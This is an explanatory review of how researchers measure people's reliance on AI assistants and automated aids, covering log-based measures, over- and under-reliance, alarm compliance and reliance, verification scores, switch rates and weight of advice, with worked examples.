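# Measuring reliance on AI assistants from behavior and interaction logs

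## What it means to measure reliance from behavior

Reliance on an AI assistant is the observable use of the assistant's output in a person's own decision or work. A doctor who changes a diagnosis after reading an AI system's suggestion relies on it, and so does a programmer who keeps a block of generated code. Researchers who measure reliance from behavior record actions like these, in experiments or in the logs of working products, and turn them into numbers. (Research on alarms gives the word a narrower sense.)

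Interest in measuring reliance predates chatbots. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a review of how people work with automated systems, describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The review also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. People can rely on a machine too much or too little, and a useful measure has to distinguish both from ordinary use. Reliance on an autopilot is fairly easy to observe, because someone either engages it or doesn't. It is harder to observe with an assistant that writes text, because people copy some of the text, rewrite some of it and ignore the rest.

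### What a log holds and what it misses

Suppose a volunteer at a tenants' advice service is writing a leaflet. She asks a chat assistant how much notice a landlord must give before raising the rent. The assistant answers "two months" in a 200-word reply. She copies 120 of those words into a document, edits them down to 90, adds 210 of her own, and sends the 300-word leaflet to the printer.

The assistant's provider would have her question, the reply, the time of each and, if the interface records them, any clicks on the copy button. It would not have the leaflet, which was written in another program. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed the personal questions people ask chatbots, points out that usage data often leave it unclear whether the user followed the advice.

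Software on the volunteer's own computer would record more. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, had 40 freelance developers install a recorder that stored their mouse and keyboard actions along with screenshots. A recording like this would include the volunteer's pasting, editing and sending. It still would not show what she believed about notice periods before she asked, whether she phoned a colleague to confirm the answer, or whether two months is correct.

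### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Asking people how much they trust the assistant doesn't fill these gaps, because trust is different from reliance. Lee and See write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior." They define trust as the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. To explain how trust leads to reliance, they draw on the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent the action. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

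People can also rely on advice they distrust. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank customer who distrusts an advisor but decides that following the advice is the best available option. The volunteer may likewise have pasted the assistant's text because the printer closed at five, rather than because they trusted it.

So a trust questionnaire is a good way to measure trust but a poor way to measure reliance. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022), a position paper on research into explaining AI decisions, warns that researchers who only use questionnaires may wrongly conclude that people will use a system, while those who only observe behavior may wrongly conclude that people trust it. It cites an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which participants rated some decision aids as more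 trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) found that studies often used reliance as a proxy for trust or treated the two as the same.

A questionnaire could instead ask people directly how often they use the assistant's text without checking it, but people are reluctant to admit this and remember it poorly. In interviews reported in *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), 14 participants talked about their use of AI, and those who described uncritical dependence placed it in the past. Perhaps they had changed, or perhaps they were reluctant to admit that they were still dependent. Cheng and colleagues compared memory with records for 52 people who donated their chat histories. Only 12 correctly named the role in which they most often used the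 chatbot. Some of this large mismatch may have arisen because participants understood the categories differently from how the software applied them when sorting their messages.

Reliance describes what someone did, without judging whether they were right to do it. Reliance is appropriate when the person follows correct output and rejects incorrect output in each case. Earlier work on automation did not always adopt this demanding standard. Schemmer and colleagues recount a 2008 argument by Wang and colleagues that if a machine is right 99% of the time and a person 50% of the time, it is appropriate for the person to always rely on the machine. Under the case-by-case standard, a person who did this would be relying inappropriately in 1% of cases.

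The better view depends on whether people could have spotted the errors. Schemmer and colleagues accept that if a system's errors are random and leave no pattern to detect, the best policy is to follow whichever is more accurate on average, the person or the system. Judging case by case makes sense when some errors are systematic, because an attentive person may catch them. A count of how often people followed wrong answers doesn't show whether they could have spotted the errors.

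### From trace to number

Researchers build every behavioral measure in the same stages. They take an event from the record, code it by a rule, choose a numerator and a denominator, and then make a claim about the user. The leaflet shows how much each stage matters.

Take the pasting and editing as the events, and let the coding rule be that a word counts as the assistant's if the volunteer pasted it and it still stands in the final text. The numerator is 90. Three denominators are available:

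- Divided by the 300 words of the leaflet, the result is 30%, the share of her text that came from the assistant.
- Divided by the 200 words of the reply, it is 45%, the share of the assistant's text that she used.
- Divided by the 120 words she copied, it is 75%, the share of the copied text that survived her editing.

All of these are correct, and someone could publish any of them as "the reliance rate." Acceptance rates for code suggestions involve the same kind of choice.

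The coding rule may matter even more. Readers need the leaflet for the notice period, and the phrase "two months" makes up less than 1% of its words. If the volunteer had taken only that phrase from the assistant and written the rest herself, a word count would put her reliance near zero, even though that fact came from the assistant. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, make the general point that people can rely on a language model for a word, a sentence or a whole topic, and can accept one part of an answer while rejecting another.

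Padmakumar and colleagues start from a different worry. Two programmers can hand in similar code when one asked the tool to do the whole task and the other split it up, asked for help with parts and checked each one. Their measure, the offloading score, tries to capture the work that the tool replaced. Software first groups the recorded keystrokes, clicks and screenshots into steps, each with its own small goal. A language model then picks out the steps in which the person used an AI tool, and replaces each of them with the steps an average user would have needed without it. If the observed work has *n* steps and the reconstructed work has *m*, the score is

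(*m* − *n*) / *m*.

Someone who finished in 12 steps a job that would have taken 20 alone scores 8/20, or 0.4.

The arithmetic is simple, and nearly all of the difficulty is in estimating *m*, which nobody observed. Padmakumar and colleagues checked their reconstruction by showing people a sample of the steps, and the raters judged over 85% of them plausible. This is reassuring about the typical case but weaker evidence about any particular programmer, because the reconstruction describes an average user. The score also counts every step equally, so it measures what the paper calls "cognitive effort" only to the extent that steps take similar effort.

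A sound number can still mislead at the last stage, the claim about the user. Suppose two volunteers each paste the assistant's paragraph without changing it. One has handled rent disputes for ten years, reads the paragraph and recognizes every statement in it as correct. The other doesn't read it. The log records the same event for both, text accepted with no edits. "100% accepted" accurately describes how much of the output each volunteer used, but as a statement about oversight it is badly wrong about one of them, because only the first checked the text.

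Other traces are of limited help in distinguishing the expert from the careless volunteer. The expert may need only eight seconds to approve the paragraph, while the volunteer may leave it on the screen for ten minutes while doing something else. Edits are ambiguous too, since a person can soften the tone of a sentence and leave a wrong number in it. If the paragraph happens to be right, even the finished leaflets will be equally good. Telling the two people apart requires further evidence, such as a record that one of them opened the statute, or knowledge of what each would have written without help.

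### Ground truth and the three facts

Ground truth is an independently established correct answer against which researchers can score both the AI's advice and the person's decision. In the notice period example, it is the period the law requires. Over-reliance is following the AI when its output is wrong, and under-reliance is not following it when its output is right. For Ibrahim and colleagues, over-reliance also includes delegating a task that the person should not have delegated. Researchers cannot identify that kind of over-reliance by comparing answers with ground truth.

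Studies differ, however, on which cases they count. Suppose the law requires three months' notice, so the leaflet is wrong. The broader definition counts this as over-reliance regardless of what the volunteer believed beforehand. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call this the traditional view and found it in 10 of the 22 experimental papers they reviewed. Schemmer and colleagues count it as over-reliance only if she first believed it was three months and the assistant misled her into changing her mind. They leave the case out if she already believed it was two months, because the assistant only confirmed her mistake. They likewise restrict under-reliance to people who start out wrong and reject correct advice. Their paired scores, RAIR and RSR, are based on this narrower definition, which another 10 of the 22 papers used.

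The narrower definition seems closer to what most people mean by relying on something. Schemmer and colleagues add an ethical reason for it: it matters whether an AI system talked someone into an error or whether the person would have made it anyway. The price is that it demands more data. A full score for appropriate reliance needs three facts about each case:

1. what the person would have done alone;
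2. whether the AI's output was right;
3. what the person finally did.

Without the first fact, the person's unaided answer, a researcher can compute how often people and the AI agree, but can't tell whether a person relied on the AI or reached the same answer independently. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the person can make a prediction unaided, and that researchers have access to that prediction from before the person sees the AI's recommendation. Without the second fact, a researcher can see that someone changed an answer but not whether the change was a good idea. Without the third, a researcher knows only what the assistant offered.

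Kinds of study differ mainly in which of these facts they can supply.

| Kind of study | What the person would have done alone | Whether the output was right | What the person finally did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment that asks before and after the advice | Yes, from the first answer | Yes, if the task has ground truth | Yes |
| Experiment that shows the advice from the start | No; a group without AI gives only an average | Yes, if the task has ground truth | Yes |
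| Study with planted errors | Only if researchers ask first | Yes, for the errors they planted | Yes |
| Screen and keyboard recording | Only as an estimate | Only with a separate test | Yes |
| Logs of accepted and edited suggestions | No | Rarely | In part |
| Chat logs | Rarely | Sometimes, from the text | Rarely |

The first row explains why 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide, see the advice and then decide again. This procedure also yields agreement and switch rates, but it is an artificial way to use an assistant. The volunteer asked about notice periods because she had not written down an answer of her own, and a long conversation may have no single moment when she decides.

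The second fact can be missing even when the records are good, because the user's question may have no single correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes this point about personal and moral advice generally, which would include asking a chatbot whether to leave a partner. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such cases by outcomes. Over-reliance would then mean relying on the model and not getting the result one wanted, and under-reliance would mean failing without the model when one would have succeeded with it.

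This works without an answer key, but researchers still need to know what would have happened otherwise. Under-reliance is defined in those terms, and the definition of over-reliance would attribute to the model some failures that would have happened anyway. Researchers may also have to wait weeks for the outcome. Cheng and colleagues instead measured how often people ask a chatbot to make a judgment or decision for them, regardless of what they do with the reply, which can be observed earlier and more easily.

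## What was borrowed from research on alarms and automation

The contrast between over-reliance and under-reliance is older than AI assistants. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), described the errors people make with machines they are free to switch on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See adopt both terms, with their cruise ship as an example of misuse and their paper mills as an example of disuse. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, describe the same two errors as relying on an aid too much and under-using it, which is close to the wording in current studies of AI advice. Parasuraman and Riley also blamed designers and managers, who can cause both misuse and disuse when they automate a job without thinking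 about the people left to supervise it.

Researchers can measure misuse by counting two kinds of error, which Skitka uses in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. A commission error happens when someone follows an automated directive without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it. An omission error happens when someone misses a problem because the aid did not detect it. Signs of disuse include ignoring a correct alarm or responding to it late.

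In Skitka's experiment, 80 students performed a simulated flight task in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong response to another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges were always accurate. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations.

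The students did this even though they underrated the aid, estimating that its directives were correct about 82% of the time when the actual figure was 94%. Overall, the aid helped them respond correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without it. Looking only at the errors would suggest that the aid did harm.

The omission result is convincing because the unaided group shows how many events people miss without the aid. Skitka had no such comparison for commission errors, reasoning that nobody can follow a directive they never received. The study therefore doesn't show how many of the 3.92 errors the students would have made without the aid.

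### Compliance and reliance

Omission and commission errors correspond to two ways of responding to an alarm, which Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting as if there is a problem when the alarm sounds. Reliance, in this narrower sense, is acting as if there is no problem while the alarm is silent. A nurse who walks to the bedside when a monitor beeps complies with it, and one who does paperwork while it stays quiet relies on it.

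How much a person should comply depends on the alarm's positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that there is a problem given that the alarm has sounded. How much a person should rely on silence depends on the negative predictive value (NPV), the probability that there is no problem given that the alarm is silent. Bayes' theorem gives the first of these as

PPV = *p*(alarm | problem) × *p*(problem) / [*p*(alarm | problem) × *p*(problem) + *p*(alarm | no problem) × *p*(no problem)],

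and the formula for NPV has the same form.

Suppose the monitor beeps for 90% of real problems and for 5% of harmless readings. If 20 readings in 1,000 are real problems, it beeps correctly 18 times and falsely 49 times, so its PPV is 18/67, or 27%. It stays silent for the other 933 readings and is wrong about two of them, so its NPV is 99.8%. On a ward where half of all readings are real problems, the same monitor would have a PPV of 95% and an NPV of about 90%. Predictive values therefore depend on the setting as well as the device. Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on designers who choose an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the problem is.

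Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that compliance (responding to an alarm) should depend only on PPV, the probability that an alarm is correct, and reliance (not acting while the device is silent) only on NPV, the probability that silence is correct. The problems that the device misses are irrelevant once an alarm has sounded, and its false alarms are irrelevant while it is silent. If people respond this way, the two behaviors are independent, and researchers need to measure both.

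Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. The gauge did so on 40 of the 80 trials. One group worked unaided and the other three had an alarm. The researchers told students with an imperfect alarm which kind of error to expect. The predictive values below follow from the number of errors of each kind.

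| Alarm | PPV | NPV | Average response time to a true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 100% | 100% | 0.41 seconds |
| 32 false alarms | 56% | 100% | 1.69 seconds |
| 32 misses | 100% | 56% | 0.37 seconds |

Compliance was as predicted. Students whose alarm often missed problems still responded to it as quickly as students with a perfect alarm, while those who had experienced false alarms took four times as long.

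False alarms apparently reduced reliance as well as compliance. In the false-alarm group, silence always meant that the gauge was fine, so the students could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. To see whether they did, Dixon and colleagues measured tracking errors during the quiet part of each trial, since watching the gauge takes attention away from the joystick. The false-alarm group tracked clearly worse than the group with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were checking the gauge even when the alarm was silent.

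Tracking errors measure reliance only indirectly, though. Dixon and colleagues point out that students may have glanced at the gauge early so that they could judge the next alarm faster, which they might do even if they trusted the silence completely. These students were slower to respond when the alarm came, which counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because they might have been slower still without the early glances. Another possibility is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses and so damage people's opinion of the whole device.

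Wiczorek and colleagues designed their experiment so that both kinds of error were equally easy to notice. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits. In half of the blocks, a red cue ("threat") or a green cue ("no threat") came before each grid, and after every answer the students learned whether they were right. The researchers measured each student's threshold for reporting a target:

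*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and a lower *c* means that the student reports targets more readily. Compliance is *c* without cues minus *c* after a red cue. Reliance is *c* after a green cue minus *c* without cues. A score of zero on either measure means that the cue did not change *c*. Suppose a student without cues reports a target in 70% of the grids that have one and 30% of those that don't. The student's *c* is then 0. If red cues raise those figures to 90% and 60%, *c* falls to −0.77 and compliance is 0.77.

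With PPV fixed at 90%, compliance was similar whether NPV was 75% or 95%. With NPV fixed at 90%, students relied on the green cue when PPV was 95% but not at all when it was 75%. So they disregarded good information about safety because the same device gave too many false warnings. With only 15 students in each condition, the study is weak evidence that NPV has no effect on compliance. But the overall pattern matches what Dixon and colleagues found, and the greater visibility of false alarms can't easily explain it here.

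An experiment by Wickens and Colcombe, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, seems to contradict this. Student pilots did better at a simulated flying task when their collision alert became more prone to false alarms. But Wickens and Colcombe added the false alarms by lowering the alert's threshold, which also reduced misses. From their counts for the simple on-off alert, PPV fell from 78% to 72% while NPV rose from 71% to 82%. The pilots had better reason to trust the alert when it was silent, and could give more attention to flying. Two versions of a real product are also likely to differ in both PPV and NPV, which makes them harder to compare.

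Studies of AI advice mostly use "reliance" for following a recommendation, which alarm researchers would call compliance, so findings about "reliance" in the two fields may concern different behaviors. When the volunteer from the tenants' advice service pastes the assistant's "two months" into her leaflet, she complies with it. She would rely on the assistant in Meyer's sense if she asked it to check her finished leaflet and sent the leaflet to the printer after seeing no objection to the notice period. A log is much more likely to capture compliance, because pasting text is an event it can record, while leaving a sentence unchanged produces no event.

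### Comparing checks with a standard

An error count uses only the times when the aid is wrong, and there may be just one in a session. A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology developed a way to measure how carefully people check an aid while it is still right. Their participants, mostly engineering students, supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a valve leaked or a sensor broke, an aid sounded an alarm and proposed a diagnosis, and the participant decided which repair to order. The readings needed to verify the diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, which then showed its reading for ten seconds. The click log therefore recorded nearly all the evidence each participant looked up.

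Each fault had known symptoms, so the researchers could list the readings that an operator needed to confirm a diagnosis. The verification score is the share of the listed readings that the operator opened before ordering a repair. Someone who opens three of four listed readings scores 0.75, however many other readings they open.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, used this score with 23 students. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail. About half also saw it fail during training, when it twice gave no alarm for a real fault. In the main session, the students who had seen it fail looked at about 19 readings a minute while the aid was silent, compared with 14 for the others. When the aid first missed a fault in that session, 18% of the students who had seen it fail in training also missed the fault, compared with 80% of those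 who had only been warned.

The training made no difference to how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the listed readings, and at the end of the session 74% of all students followed a false diagnosis. This fits Meyer's distinction, because the students had become more wary when the aid raised no alarm but no warier of its diagnoses. It also means that measuring how people check one function of an assistant may be a poor guide to how they check another.

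Checking predicted who would catch the false diagnosis. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, students who later caught the false diagnosis had opened 89% of the listed readings, compared with 49% for those who later followed it. The percentages given imply that only about six students caught it, so the size of this gap is uncertain. Its direction agrees with the group's first experiment of this kind, which had 24 participants. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of them followed a false diagnosis, and that few people did so after checking everything necessary.

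Manzey and colleagues then ran two larger experiments, with less simple results. In the first, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid and 14 worked without it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. While it was right, students opened 93.5% of the readings they needed, though they did slightly less well on faults that took more steps to verify. Over time they opened fewer readings that were useful but not necessary. They had mostly learned which readings they could skip, but a plain count of clicks would have made them look less careful.

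Eighteen of the 42 students followed the aid's false diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly. This comparison, which was missing for Skitka's commission errors, shows that the aid caused most of the mistakes. Yet 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to tell that the aid was wrong. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey note in *Misuse of automation* that in earlier experiments, too, up to half of the people who followed a false diagnosis had first looked up all the evidence.

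The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than those who didn't, but only when the readings contradicted the aid. The two groups had spent equal time per reading while the aid was right, which suggests that the difference didn't come from one group being more careful in general. The extra time may well be a result of noticing the contradiction rather than the reason they noticed it, so time per reading would be a poor way to predict who will catch a mistake.

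In the second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a false diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Only the fifth student knew that the evidence contradicted the aid and followed the aid anyway. Manzey and colleagues call the behavior of the four "looking-but-not-seeing." These numbers are very small, and a student who saw the low reading and explained it away might also have misremembered it a moment later. But of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall the readings they had checked, so the questions do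 seem to distinguish students who checked attentively from those who opened the readings without taking them in.

Seeing the aid fail mattered here too. Of the 44 students who had already seen it give a wrong diagnosis, two followed the final one, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. In the longer sessions, an early failure sharply reduced students' trust. Trust partly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but the students still checked nearly everything. A researcher who looked only at the trust ratings would have expected them to check less.

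### How much checking is enough

The Berlin researchers call insufficient checking "complacency." Judging that someone checked too little requires a standard for how much they should have checked, an idea the researchers take from Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki. An operator who misses a failure has not necessarily checked too little. Operators with several tasks can't watch everything at once, and even one who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs. An operator who checks very little may also be lucky and miss nothing.

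The list of necessary readings is a sensible standard, but it describes complete verification, which is not always the best policy. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, the aid was wrong about one fault in 19, and a wrong repair order wasted the 60 seconds that a repair takes. If a full check took ten seconds, checking all 19 diagnoses would take 190 seconds and save about 60, so never checking would be better if only time mattered. On a real spacecraft, a wrong repair could do far more harm than wasting a minute, and checking would be well worth the time. The students did not know the error rate and had been told to check every diagnosis, so a low score does show that they checked less than the researchers had asked. Whether they checked too little for their own good depends on how much harm a wrong repair would do.

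Complete verification is harder to define for chat and code assistants. The volunteer could confirm the notice period by opening the statute, phoning a colleague or remembering a case from last month. Any one of these might be enough, so none of them is necessary. The Berlin students, by contrast, could get the readings only by clicking. Researchers can recreate this situation for narrow tasks. If an answer rests on a single document that the user has never seen, the user must at least open the document to verify the answer. A request like "make this letter friendlier" has no obvious list of checks.

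The alarm experiments also depended on researchers knowing the true state of the system on every trial. For most of what people ask an assistant, nobody knows whether the answer is correct. Researchers can have experts grade a sample of answers, but the accuracy they measure applies only to similar questions, just as the monitor's PPV applied only to one ward. An assistant that is right about 95% of routine tenancy questions may do much worse on the disputes that reach a specialist.

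The digit-search experiment was also more repetitive than using an assistant. The students searching for the digit 3 saw 200 red or green cues and found out every time whether they had answered correctly. With that much repetition and feedback, people can learn how far to trust a cue, and researchers can estimate a stable threshold for each person. An assistant's replies vary in subject, length and difficulty, and users may never learn which ones were wrong. Silence is also hard to define for a chat assistant, since any reply leaves out many things it might have warned about. Meyer's distinction applies more naturally to tools that repeatedly raise the same kind of alert, such as a code checker that either flags a line or doesn't.

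The finding that people can look at information without taking it in is easier to apply to AI assistants, because it doesn't depend on predictive values or a complete list of checks. The Berlin students had hours of training, explicit warnings and readings that plainly contradicted the aid, yet some opened all the evidence and missed what it showed. Someone who opens a long web page to confirm one sentence in a chatbot's answer has a harder job and usually less preparation. A click on a source is therefore weak evidence that the person verified the claim. A better test would be to ask people immediately afterwards what the source contained, as Manzey and colleagues did with their readings.

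## Experiments that ask twice: agreement, switching and weight of advice

In a two-answer experiment, each participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. The researcher treats a change between the two answers as evidence of reliance. If the volunteer at the tenants' advice service took part, her first answer would show what she would have written about notice periods without the assistant, which a chat log can't show.

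Psychologists developed this procedure to study advice between people. It is also called the "judge-advisor system," in which the judge makes the decision and the advisor makes a recommendation. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) traces this research to 1997 and reports its main finding, that judges often move only part of the way toward the advice. How far they move depends on what they already know, how uncertain they are and how expert they think the advisor is. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarizes the same research and adds that people stick too closely to their own first estimates.

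Studies of AI advice use the same steps, with an AI as the advisor. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, made a binary prediction, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and predicted again. They also had to identify the features the AI had highlighted, which ensured that they read the advice but probably made them read it more closely than they otherwise would have.

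In a one-answer design, the advice is on the screen from the start and the participant answers once. This is closer to how people use assistants, but the researcher doesn't learn what the participant would have answered alone. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues that used both one-answer and two-answer designs. Participants predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. Some saw a statistical tool's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the tool's.

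### Agreement and switching

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, which researchers can calculate from either design:

agreement rate = final answers that match the advice / all decisions.

The switch rate requires a first answer:

switch rate = changes from disagreement to the AI's answer / initial disagreements.

Suppose participants make 100 decisions, each with two options. For each decision, three digits record whether the first answer, the advice and the final answer were correct (1) or wrong (0).

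| Code | What happened | Decisions | Final answer matches advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Right at first, and the advice was right too | 45 | Yes |
| 011 | Wrong at first, switched to correct advice | 15 | Yes |
| 010 | Wrong at first, rejected correct advice | 10 | No |
| 000 | Wrong at first, and the advice was wrong too | 10 | Yes |
| 101 | Right at first, rejected wrong advice | 12 | No |
| 100 | Right at first, switched to wrong advice | 8 | Yes |

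The final answer matches the advice in 45 + 15 + 10 + 8 = 78 decisions, so the agreement rate is 78%. The first answer differs from the advice in 15 + 10 + 12 + 8 = 45 decisions. Participants switched in 15 + 8 = 23 of these, which gives a switch rate of 23/45, or 51%.

The agreement rate overstates how much these participants depended on the AI. In 55 of the 78 agreements (the 45 coded 111 and the 10 coded 000), they had chosen the AI's answer before seeing it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) formalizes this point for court judges who see an algorithm's recommendation. In its model, a judge follows the recommendation with some probability and otherwise makes the decision they would have made without it. That decision sometimes matches the recommendation, so judges agree with the algorithm at least as often as they follow it.

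The gap can be much larger than in the example. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 12 radiologists read 120 knee MRI scans with a simulated AI. Their final diagnoses matched the AI's 71% of the time, but they changed a diagnosis to match it in only 3% of cases. In another study, seven orthopedists looking for fractures in X-rays agreed with their AI 72% of the time and changed their answers to match it in 19% of cases. The X-ray study had only 12 images, so the 19% is a rough figure. Still, anyone who saw only the agreement rates would think the two groups used the AI about equally.

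Two accurate judges should agree often, even if neither influences the other. The radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own, and the AI was right 80%. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 67% of two-option questions (0.79 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.20).

Readers also have to check how a paper defines "switch rate." Campagner and colleagues note that some researchers count every change of answer, whether or not it ends in agreement with the AI, and divide by all recommendations. Others count only changes to the AI's answer but still divide by all recommendations. Dividing those changes by all recommendations instead of by disagreements lowers the switch rate in the example from 51% to 23%. Dividing by disagreements better shows how people respond to opposing advice, but it leaves fewer cases to estimate from, 45 instead of 100 in the example.

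### Weight of advice

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way toward the advice. The usual measure is

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

Suppose the volunteer estimates that 200 households in her district are behind on rent. The assistant's estimate is 280, and she settles on 220. Her estimate moved by 20 out of the 80 that separated it from the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. If a researcher codes the answers to a two-option question as 0 and 1, every disagreement has a weight of 0 or 1, and the average of those weights is the switch rate.

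The ratio can also fall outside this range. If she overshoots the advice and answers 300, the weight is 1.25. If she moves away from the advice to 180, it is −0.25. Some papers define the measure with absolute values, as Campagner and colleagues do in their list of formulas. Her move to 180 would then score +0.25, the same as an equal move toward the advice.

Small gaps between the first estimate and the advice cause more trouble. If her first estimate is 279 and she ends at 284, she has moved five households when the gap was one, so the weight is 5. Averaging this with the earlier 0.25 gives a mean weight of 2.6, even though she barely changed her estimate. If her first estimate is 280, the gap is zero and the weight is undefined.

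Researchers can avoid these problems by leaving out cases with very small gaps or by using a pooled estimate that weights each case by the square of its gap. For the volunteer's two cases, the pooled estimate is (80 × 20 + 1 × 5) / (80² + 1²), or 0.25, so the trivial case barely affects it. Limiting every ratio to between 0 and 1 would also reduce these problems, but it turns every move away from the advice into a zero. The average would then be above zero even if people ignored the advice and adjusted their estimates up and down at random.

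In an experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri, 69 participants played the role of a city manager and made forecasts about municipal tasks. When two AI systems both gave advice, participants kept roughly a third of the weight on their own first forecast and gave the rest to the AI advice.

### Switching when people know how good the AI is

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used the two-answer design to test whether people rely less on a poor advisor when they know it is poor. The 545 participants read transcripts of a 1950s television game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and only one is telling the truth. Each participant read five transcripts and guessed who was genuine, and only afterward learned that an AI had guessed too. For each transcript, they could then keep their own guess or submit the AI's.

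The guesses came from a real language model, but the researchers picked the transcripts so that the model was right about one, two or three of the five. Only some participants learned this accuracy before deciding.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

When people were not told how accurate the AI was, they switched to its advice about equally often whether it was good or bad. Disclosing the accuracy reduced switching to the two weaker advisors and made no significant difference for the best one. Bhattacharya and colleagues explain this by participants' expectations. Those who were not told the accuracy guessed, on average, that the AI was right about three times in five. This was true of the best advisor, so participants learned nothing new when its accuracy was disclosed.

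These percentages are shares of all decisions, including those where the participant and the AI already agreed. If first guesses matched the AI's a third of the time, as they would by chance with three contestants, the overall figure of 21% would correspond to a switch rate of about 31% among disagreements. The comparison between hidden and disclosed accuracy is still reliable, because the researchers assigned people at random and both groups read the same transcripts. Comparisons between advisors are less reliable, because each advisor came with different transcripts, which may have produced more or fewer disagreements.

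### Switching and trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, counted switches only when a person's first answer disagreed with the AI's, and asked whether trust predicts them. Sixty laypeople answered two-option science questions, half of them with an AI that overstated its confidence, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, answered again, learned who had been right, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

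The researchers then grouped the disagreements by the trust rating the person had given just before. The correlation between trust level and switch rate was between 0.80 and 0.95. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

This correlation is between averages, so trust could still be a poor guide to reliance in any single decision. Grouping hundreds of decisions by trust level removes most of the variation between them, which allows a correlation of 0.9 even when trust predicts individual decisions poorly. The groups also mix different people, so some of the correlation may arise because trusting people switch more in general, rather than because a person switches more after their trust rises.

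Inferring trust from behavior was much less successful. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods of doing this from session records, such as using the AI's accuracy over the last five problems. On sessions not used to build the methods, the best one had a correlation of 0.51 with the trust people reported, and none was good at detecting moments of very low or very high trust. A company with similar logs would presumably do no better, and it would rarely know which answers were right.

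The study mainly tested assistants that adapt to a person's trust. When trust was below 5, the assistant added reasons for its answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. In a test with a real language model and 30 people per group, these additions reduced the share of correct advice that people rejected at low trust from 65% to 44%, and the share of wrong advice they accepted at high trust from 56% to 42%.

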